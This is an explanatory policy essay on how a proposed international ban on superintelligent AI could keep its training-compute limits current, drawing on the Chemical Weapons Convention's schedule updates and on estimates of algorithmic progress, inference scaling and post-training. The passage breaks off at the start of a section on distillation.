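# Keeping an AI ban's definitions current through standing technical advisory bodies

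## What an AI ban has to define, and why the definitions age

A treaty against dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) has to define which AI it bans in terms that a company can follow and an inspector can check. No such treaty is in force, but a full draft exists. Its central limit is on the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a limit that looked cautious when governments signed it can become lax within a few years, even if everyone complies.

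One remedy is a standing technical advisory body, a permanent group of experts who follow the science and tell governments when a definition needs changing. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has such a body, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, does not. How much an AI agreement would need one depends on the kind of definitions it uses.

### Banning by purpose and banning by list

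Drafters can define a banned thing by its purpose or outcome, or by a list or number that inspectors can check against. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) uses both kinds of definition.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's basic rule defines chemical weapons by purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone makes or holds it for a purpose the convention allows, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same rule covers precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. This general purpose criterion applies whether or not the chemical appears on any list.

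Three schedules annexed to the convention separately list the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. According to the annex, which OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reproduces with notes, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Sarin, a nerve agent, is in Schedule 1, where one of the criteria is that a chemical has little or no peaceful use. Phosgene, a choking agent used in the First World War and now an industrial ingredient, is in Schedule 3, which can include chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

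Chlorine is not in any schedule. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that industry uses it widely and that attackers have recently used it as a weapon. A cylinder of chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone rigs it to gas a street, so no one could distinguish the two uses with a list of molecules.

So the purpose rule hardly ages, because it already covers poisons that have not been invented yet. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot see a purpose. They can test a chemical in a laboratory and compare it with a schedule, and a factory manager can use the same schedule to work out what to declare. But a schedule covers only the chemicals somebody thought to list. The CWC uses both tools, and each makes up for the other's weakness. For example, the purpose rule makes an unlisted nerve agent illegal even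 if nobody has to declare it.

The AI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the same two parts in different proportions. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race towards AI far more capable than people. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition. The draft's first article forbids artificial superintelligence, which it defines by outcome, as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition makes the treaty's purpose clear enough, but inspectors could not use it as a test, because only the destruction of humanity would prove conclusively that an AI met it.

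The draft avoids the need to prove intent. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the parties are to presume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence.

This makes the draft depend far more on the number than the CWC depends on its schedules. Below the draft's lowest training limit, developers need no approval and report nothing. The general prohibition and separate restrictions on AI research still apply there, but an inspector would have little basis for calling a small training run a violation. An outdated training limit would therefore leave a gap in what an AI treaty can forbid in practice, whereas an outdated CWC schedule leaves a gap in inspections.

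Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of "AI" may be too broad, and they want further work to make clear that it excludes things like spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence that the ban doesn't cover.

### What training compute measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a particular structure. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model does well on its data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by training it further on examples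 from one field or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or carry out a task.

All of this is arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying a chip's total over the training run by the number of chips gives a rough figure for training compute, because real chips rarely run at full speed.

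Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for counting the operations used to train a model (its training compute), even though people worry about what the model can do. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. Compute is also easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Cheating is partly self-defeating, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the limit will generally get a weaker model.

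They recommend using compute as a first filter to identify which models a regulator should look at more closely, but they do not think a ban should be based on it. They leave most decisions about safeguards to later tests of the model itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and argue that regulators should not use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

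The MIRI draft limits training by a proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit it by what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. That reasoning seems right to me for a ban of this kind, though it doesn't make the proxy more accurate. A regulator deciding which safeguards a model needs can wait for test results, but a treaty meant to stop a model from existing has to apply before there is a model to test.

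(Correction: the sentence above should begin "For a ban of this kind the reply seems right: a regulator who wants to know ...".)

Before training a new model, researchers can forecast its overall loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Its individual abilities are harder to forecast because some arrive in sudden jumps, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models.

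*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of models to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, the main limit in the MIRI draft, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. When the researchers fitted curves to older models and checked them against newer ones, the curves held up well on four of six tests, but newer models kept beating them in mathematics. A fixed compute limit can therefore hold one ability roughly steady while another keeps improving, and mathematical reasoning is probably closer to what a superintelligence ban is about than the knowledge tests whose scores stayed stable.

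### The MIRI draft's numbers

The draft sets four limits.

| Limit | Figure | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run |
| Post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the run |
| Monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be at declared, monitored sites |

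An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI.

Scher and colleagues put the training limit slightly below the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected models under the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the parameters of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't take back the published models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

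The monitoring and chip limits work as a pair. Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, someone with an undeclared cluster just under the chip limit could cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit doesn't affect hobbyists; MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lower limit would cover more clusters, but small ones are hard to find. Scher and colleagues still think the limit might have to drop to eight.

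They ask readers to treat all these numbers "only as guesses" and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

### How a limit goes stale, and how governments replace it

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for writing a number into a treaty. A number prevents arguments about what vague words mean. But a compute limit becomes outdated because 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model as methods improve, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy now as it did in 1974.

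A limit may also need to be raised. Heim and Koessler note that experience may show that models above it pose little risk, or cheaper computing may bring so many small developers under the rules that oversight becomes a burden. Somebody has to weigh the reasons for raising a limit against those for lowering it, and do so again when the evidence changes.

To update a limit, someone has to notice that it no longer matches the danger, experts have to advise on a replacement, and whoever holds the legal power has to decide. The new limit then has to come into force, often after a delay that gives states and companies time to adjust. The MIRI draft would give much of the noticing and advising to a standing Coalition Technical Body (CTB).

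Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a timetable for most of this. After a state proposes a change to the schedules, the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it. If the council is in favour and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. The process takes about a year if everyone uses all the time allowed. If any state objects, the question goes to the next session of the full conference of member states.

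Changing the purpose-based definition in the body of the convention is much harder. At an amendment conference, a majority of all member states must vote in favour and none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. This arrangement makes sense because the lists need regular revision and the purpose rule rarely does. An AI treaty could likewise make its definition of superintelligence hard to change while keeping its compute limits easy to update.

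Article XV sets no deadline for submitting a proposal. Its time limits start when a state submits one, however long the problem has existed.

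## How better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit

Scher and colleagues expect models at their 10^24 FLOP limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect, because algorithms and data keep improving. How fast a fixed limit weakens depends mostly on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Central estimates of that gain range from a factor of about 2 to about 9. By the arithmetic below, a limit would last more than six years at the low estimate but only about two at the high one.

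### The drift formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the yearly gain, g, is a factor of 3, a developer who needed 9 × 10^23 FLOP for a model last year needs 3 × 10^23 this year for one just as good.

Effective compute expresses the same gain from the other side. It is the compute that a run would have needed with the methods of a chosen base year:

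effective compute = C × g^t

Here C is the training compute the developer actually uses, and t is the number of years since the base year. A treaty that caps C does nothing about g^t. To hold capability constant, the limit itself would have to shrink. If T0 is the limit on signing day and T(t) is the limit t years later, the largest permitted run stays equally capable only when T(t) × g^t = T0, which gives

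T(t) = T0 / g^t

A common value for g is 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses roughly that rate and gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. Over three years, the gain is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A 10^24 FLOP run can then match what a 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP run did at the start, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 to hold capability at its original level.

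The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Three years after signing, those chips could train a model as capable as the largest one the treaty allowed at signing, a 10^24 FLOP model, in about 27 days instead of the two years needed at the start. After about 4.2 years, the compute needed to match that model falls to 10^22 FLOP, the draft's monitoring threshold, and someone could then train its equal without telling any government.

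Other values of g move these dates a lot.

| Yearly gain g | What a 10^24 run is worth after 3 years | Constant-capability limit after 3 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit | Years until the limit falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 90 days | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.3 days | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10^27 | 10^21 | 17 hours | 2.0 |

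Better chips don't change the table, because the draft counts H100-equivalents and a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. They do make a small cluster cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times a year.

By this arithmetic, the draft's safety margin looks thin. Scher and colleagues put the training limit only slightly below many near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the limit. At g = 3, one year of gains closes that gap. By December 2026, after sixteen months of gains, a 10^24 FLOP run is equivalent to a run of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. That is slightly more compute than DeepSeek-R1 used, and Scher and colleagues placed that model above the limit too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the very largest runs at probably more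 than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, which is over four years of gains at g = 3.

### Where the estimates of g come from

The threefold figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues began with a known scaling law, which relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and the size of its training data D:

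L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues added the assumption that each parameter and each piece of data counts for a fixed percentage more every year, then looked for the percentages that best matched the results. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so reductions in parameters and data multiply. If better methods halve both the parameters and the data a developer needs every 12 months, the compute needed halves every six months.

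After comparing around 90 versions of the equation, they estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. The width of the range matters more to a treaty drafter than its middle. The MIRI draft's constant-capability limit would take almost eight years to reach the monitoring threshold at 1.8 times a year, but only two and a half years at 6.3.

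Ho and colleagues also estimated that without the transformer, the 2017 network design that now dominates language modelling, a developer would need 7.2 times as much compute to get the same improvement, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That single invention was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The study covers only pre-training, and it can't separate better data from better use of the same data. It is also too coarse to detect changes over a year or two, the timescale that would matter for a treaty. Ho and colleagues themselves distrust the 22,000-fold gain they get by applying their trend over nine years, because nothing in their dataset directly shows a gain of that size.

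Later estimates based on capability instead of text prediction are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates estimated model capability to training compute and release date. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. A second method gives ninefold, with estimates ranging from threefold to fortyfold. Developers run benchmarks on finished models, so these figures probably include post-training gains that Ho and colleagues left out.

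*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates growth in physical compute from gains due to better algorithms. Physical training compute has grown about 4.5 times a year, and better pre-training methods raise the growth in effective compute to more than tenfold a year. Anthropic's informal estimate adds a factor of 3 a year for post-training, for a total above thirtyfold. A treaty that froze physical compute would remove the factor of 4.5, leaving a gain of at least 2.2 times a year from pre-training methods alone, or nearly 7 times with post-training included.

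So 3 is a defensible value for pre-training, but probably too low for what the finished model can do. A drafter who cares about capability should look at the lower rows of the table.

### Gains that grow with scale

All of this assumes that g is the same for small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

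Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gain from better algorithms appears only in large runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

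This makes g depend on the baseline researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that use mixture of experts, a design they credit with a constant twofold saving over plain transformers. The series improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to plain transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two. A treaty that adjusted its limit by "the rate of algorithmic progress" would have to name the baseline, or the parties could honestly disagree about whether anything had changed.

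Scale-dependence also means that the drift formula may not hold equally well above and below 10^24. With a single g, the effective compute of a 10^24 run grows by the same factor as the compute needed to match the old 10^24 model shrinks. If new methods help large runs more than small ones, a 10^24 run could still be worth 2.7 × 10^25 after three years while a run of 3.7 × 10^22 fell short of the old 10^24 model. Hidden clusters would then catch up more slowly than the table suggests, which slightly helps the 16-chip cap but not the main limit.

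This evidence is limited because the largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the results are sensitive to how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which may account for much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre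 text. They also think model research mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, a benefit that a count of saved FLOP does not include.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the scale effect is real but small when new methods are compared with recent ones. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, which for this purpose resembles a compute cap. In his invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company records a gain in efficiency of about 3.3. But the new methods were used in a larger training run. If the company used them with only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, the gain at fixed compute would be 2.5.

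A compute treaty needs the second calculation. Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with its recent predecessor, so their figures need only a modest correction. He also mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains. A comparison going back to LSTMs needs a much larger correction. Companies haven't published the data that would settle the question.

### Falling loss and falling prices are not efficiency

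In November 2026 OpenAI released data that at first looked like evidence of a much higher g. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports a measure of how well OpenAI's successive base models, which have only been pre-trained, predict text they have not seen. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

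The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pre-training loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

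*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, fitted trend lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

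Multiplying g by seven would be a mistake, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date and doesn't show how much compute each model took. Raschka says he would still love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. A developer can lower the loss by finding better methods or by running more chips for longer. A compute limit would stop only the second, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

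The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly mundane explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and the company's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up on compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing. The individual scores fit this account reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. He also relays doubts about the measurement, partly because the way the models split text into tokens changed and the test sample was small.

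Loss also differs from capability. Kaplan (2026), who published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

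A limit on loss would therefore age differently from a limit on compute. A better pre-training algorithm would bring a developer to the loss limit sooner, instead of giving it a stronger model under the same limit. The limit would not block gains from post-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of those gains in reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

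Prices are an even less direct measure of g. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance, and the earlier estimates it cites vary widely. The research group Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed benchmark score may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score. Another study estimated that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 on another.

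These are prices for using a finished model, so they reflect inference compute, chip costs and the seller's profit. A company might use more compute to train a small model so that customers can run it cheaply, and the price of an answer would then fall even though training compute had risen. A treaty body that used a 24-fold fall in price as its g would cut the training limit far too much. The fall in price affects who can afford to run a model, which a training limit doesn't govern.

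### Why jumps are harder than drift

A treaty can plan for drift. If everyone agreed that g was 3, the parties could cut the limit by two-thirds every year on a fixed schedule, or set it low enough at the start to allow for the time it takes to change. If a change took a year, the starting limit would need to be a third of what it would otherwise be.

The record doesn't look that smooth. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that long periods of small refinements are separated by rare changes of architecture. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain would lower the constant-capability version of the MIRI limit from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 in one step, which is more than a margin of three would cover. That gain equals about 1.8 years of drift at g = 3, or three and a half years at the top of Ho and colleagues' interval. An average taken over years without a change of architecture would not help predict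 such a drop.

The people watching for a jump may also disagree about whether one has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* connects a recent acceleration with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Several things changed in the same few months, including increases in inference compute and the use of reinforcement learning. But one of the paper's four measures, based on a coding test that gives the model five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training for those conditions.

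An algorithm that looks ordinary in a small experiment may be valuable in a large run, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. Nobody could legally run the large experiment under a cap, so a large improvement could go unnoticed in the published literature until a government broke the treaty or the parties raised the limit.

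Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry about a stockpile of this kind. If a cap covers training but not research, companies keep finding improvements that they can't use. Someone may steal or leak these advances, and if the cap is later relaxed or a company breaks it, capability could quickly return to near the original trend. They are discussing a cap on loss, where any pre-training improvement past the limit goes unused. A compute cap leaves fewer improvements unused, because developers can apply most of them immediately at the permitted size. The rest are methods that help only in larger runs, and those are the most likely source of a jump. Larsen and colleagues still favour the loss cap, since the benefit of delay may outweigh the harm from the later catch-up, but they would much prefer it combined with limits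 on algorithmic research.

### What a ban would do to g

Every estimate of g comes from a period when companies could do research freely and spent more on compute each year. A treaty would change both conditions. The MIRI draft restricts research that advances frontier AI because Scher and colleagues expect that models would otherwise keep improving under a training cap. With fewer people looking for better methods, and no open market for what they find, g should fall, though nobody has measured by how much.

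The compute cap might slow algorithmic progress (g) even without the research rules. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the big algorithmic gains depend on scale, limiting scale makes them harder to discover as well as to use. They suggest that regulatory limits on compute could therefore slow progress substantially. If so, extrapolating a trend from the 2010s and 2020s would overstate how fast better algorithms weaken the treaty's limit.

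Two considerations point the other way. First, much of the gain that Patel and Han found came from choosing better training text. Researchers can test those choices with small runs, and a research ban written with network designs in mind could easily fail to cover them. Second, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that algorithmic research is intellectual work that AI may take over relatively early. Patel and Han similarly note that an automated researcher could try one selection of training text after another and keep whatever works. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so unless its research restrictions also cover what people do with those models, g could rise after the large training runs have stopped.

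## Capability gained outside the counted training run

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to make a model. The finished model's capabilities also depend on how long its users let it reason, what further training it gets and which tools they connect to it. Better algorithms increase the capability gained from each counted operation, but some of these other gains are not reflected in the count at all.

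Treaty drafters disagree about whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023. The MIRI draft falls between these positions, counting only processes that change a model's parameters.

| Source of added capability | What it costs | Does the MIRI draft count it? | What a counting rule would have to settle |
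|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning and repeated sampling | Inference compute on every task | No | How much inference to assume when choosing the training limit |
| Further training of an existing model | Training compute, often a small share of the original | Yes, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for older models | Whether successive runs on one model add up |
| Distillation from a stronger model | The stronger model's inference and the new model's training | Only the new model's training | Whether to add the cost of producing the data |
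| Tools, prompts and retrieval | Engineering time and some inference | No | Whether the limit applies to a model or to a whole system |

### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

A language model writes one token at a time and uses computation for each, so a reasoning model uses more computation when it works through more steps. A user can also have a model attempt the same problem many times and use a test or a second model to pick the best attempt. Both methods use inference compute and do not change the model's parameters.

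Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives an exchange rate, which he takes from 2023 work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. An earlier version of the analysis, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, has a rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If a user multiplies inference by m, then

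equivalent training compute = C × m^0.7

where C is the compute that went into training. Ten times the inference is worth about 5 times the training, and a hundred times is worth about 25. Ord's own example starts exactly at the MIRI limit: a 10^24 FLOP model with 10,000 times the inference might perform like a 10^27 FLOP model. (The formula gives 6 × 10^26.) *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) works with a more generous rate, under which a developer can halve training compute, double inference and lose nothing.

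No such formula holds for every m. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that the trade often works over a few orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Beyond that, extra inference adds less and less capability. Ord accepts that many methods reach a plateau, but points out that companies keep finding ways to use more compute before reaching it. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

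During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's worry against the MIRI draft's limits in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). The study matched public test results with estimates of each model's training compute, grouped the results by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

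The gap between 111,300 and 1.6 million tokens is about 14-fold, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla reports it as 1.4, which would match Ord's rule almost exactly. With the corrected figure, inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than Ord's rule implies, and a hundredfold increase in inference would be worth about 50 times the training compute instead of 25. Inference would be a better substitute still if the models with less training are smaller, because each of their tokens would take fewer operations.

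The study's other findings are more reassuring for a treaty. In every release period, scores levelled off as token use rose. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. The clearest comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b (about 5.5 × 10^23 training FLOP) and gpt-oss-120b (about 4.9 × 10^24), which fall on either side of the MIRI limit. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from each increase in reasoning on SciCode, a scientific programming test, though the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench. These gains are rough estimates because they come from only two reasoning settings per model.

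The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. This fits a theoretical result in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which models a judge picking the best of many sampled answers. In that model, using extra compute for more samples beats using it for more training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Extra inference therefore probably helps a capped model least on the kind of work most relevant to a superintelligence ban. The exception may be hard problems whose answers a computer can check with little computation, such as some programming and mathematics, where Ord expects extra inference to help most. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't cover repeated sampling, so they can't confirm this or rule it out.

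People can also divide inference compute unevenly among tasks, which an average doesn't show. A developer who trains a model ten times as long can't reserve the extra compute for particular tasks, but a user can apply 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute to one hard problem and nothing extra to the rest. Ord thinks this may raise the risk from people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons.

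As Ord puts it, current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use them. When training starts, nobody knows how much inference future users will run on each task.

Drafters could instead assume a generous amount of inference when they choose the training limit. Suppose they want to hold capability at what a 10^24 FLOP model achieves with the usual inference of the day, but expect users eventually to make good use of 100 times as much inference. By Ord's rule, they would have to divide the limit by 25, which gives 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Three years of algorithmic progress at a threefold yearly gain would require about the same cut. Drafters shouldn't just multiply the two cuts, since benchmark-based estimates of progress probably already include some of the gain from reasoning. They would also have to revisit the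 amount of inference they assume, because on most of the tests Ruiloba Portilla examined, the number of tokens models could use before their performance levelled off grew over time.

### Further training of an existing model

Post-training starts from an already trained model, so a small amount of compute can add a lot of capability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that post-training and similar enhancements could improve a model by up to as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, usually took about 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was 14%.

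They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws that justify a threshold describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning used too little compute to change the total much. Counting fine-tuning would also be burdensome, because many companies fine-tune the same model many times, and each version would need a new measurement. Regulators could account for the gains when choosing the threshold and testing the finished model.

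The claim about size now looks outdated. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP. A count that left out reinforcement learning would miss about half the total. Ord adds that the model didn't seem to improve much for the compute used, so reinforcement learning may add less capability than the same amount of pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute and lists it among the gaps in current thresholds.

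The European Union's AI Act points towards a broader count than Heim and Koessler wanted. Under one of its recitals, which are explanatory passages that precede the legal articles, the total covers compute used to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

The MIRI draft defines a "training run" broadly, to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimises the parameters. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for older models. Without it, a developer could add almost 10^24 FLOP to a model already far above the threshold.

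The 10^23 FLOP limit restricts further training more tightly when the older model is larger. It is 1% of the original training compute for a 10^25 FLOP model, which is enough for ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.1% for a 10^26 FLOP model. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's would exceed the limit a thousandfold. A developer can do up to 10^22 FLOP of further training without reporting it. That is about 0.3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so some useful fine-tuning of published models would not have to be reported.

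A final text would need to settle two details. First, the draft's articles on definitions and training limits apply to each run, but leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model add up. A cumulative count would need a record that follows the model from one developer to the next, which Hooker notes is difficult when companies publish models between stages and others continue training them. Second, the text should specify whether the count includes both parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts (inference) and its parameters are then changed based on the results (training). The draft's wording, "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", suggests that both count, but the rule should make this explicit.

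### Distillation from a stronger model

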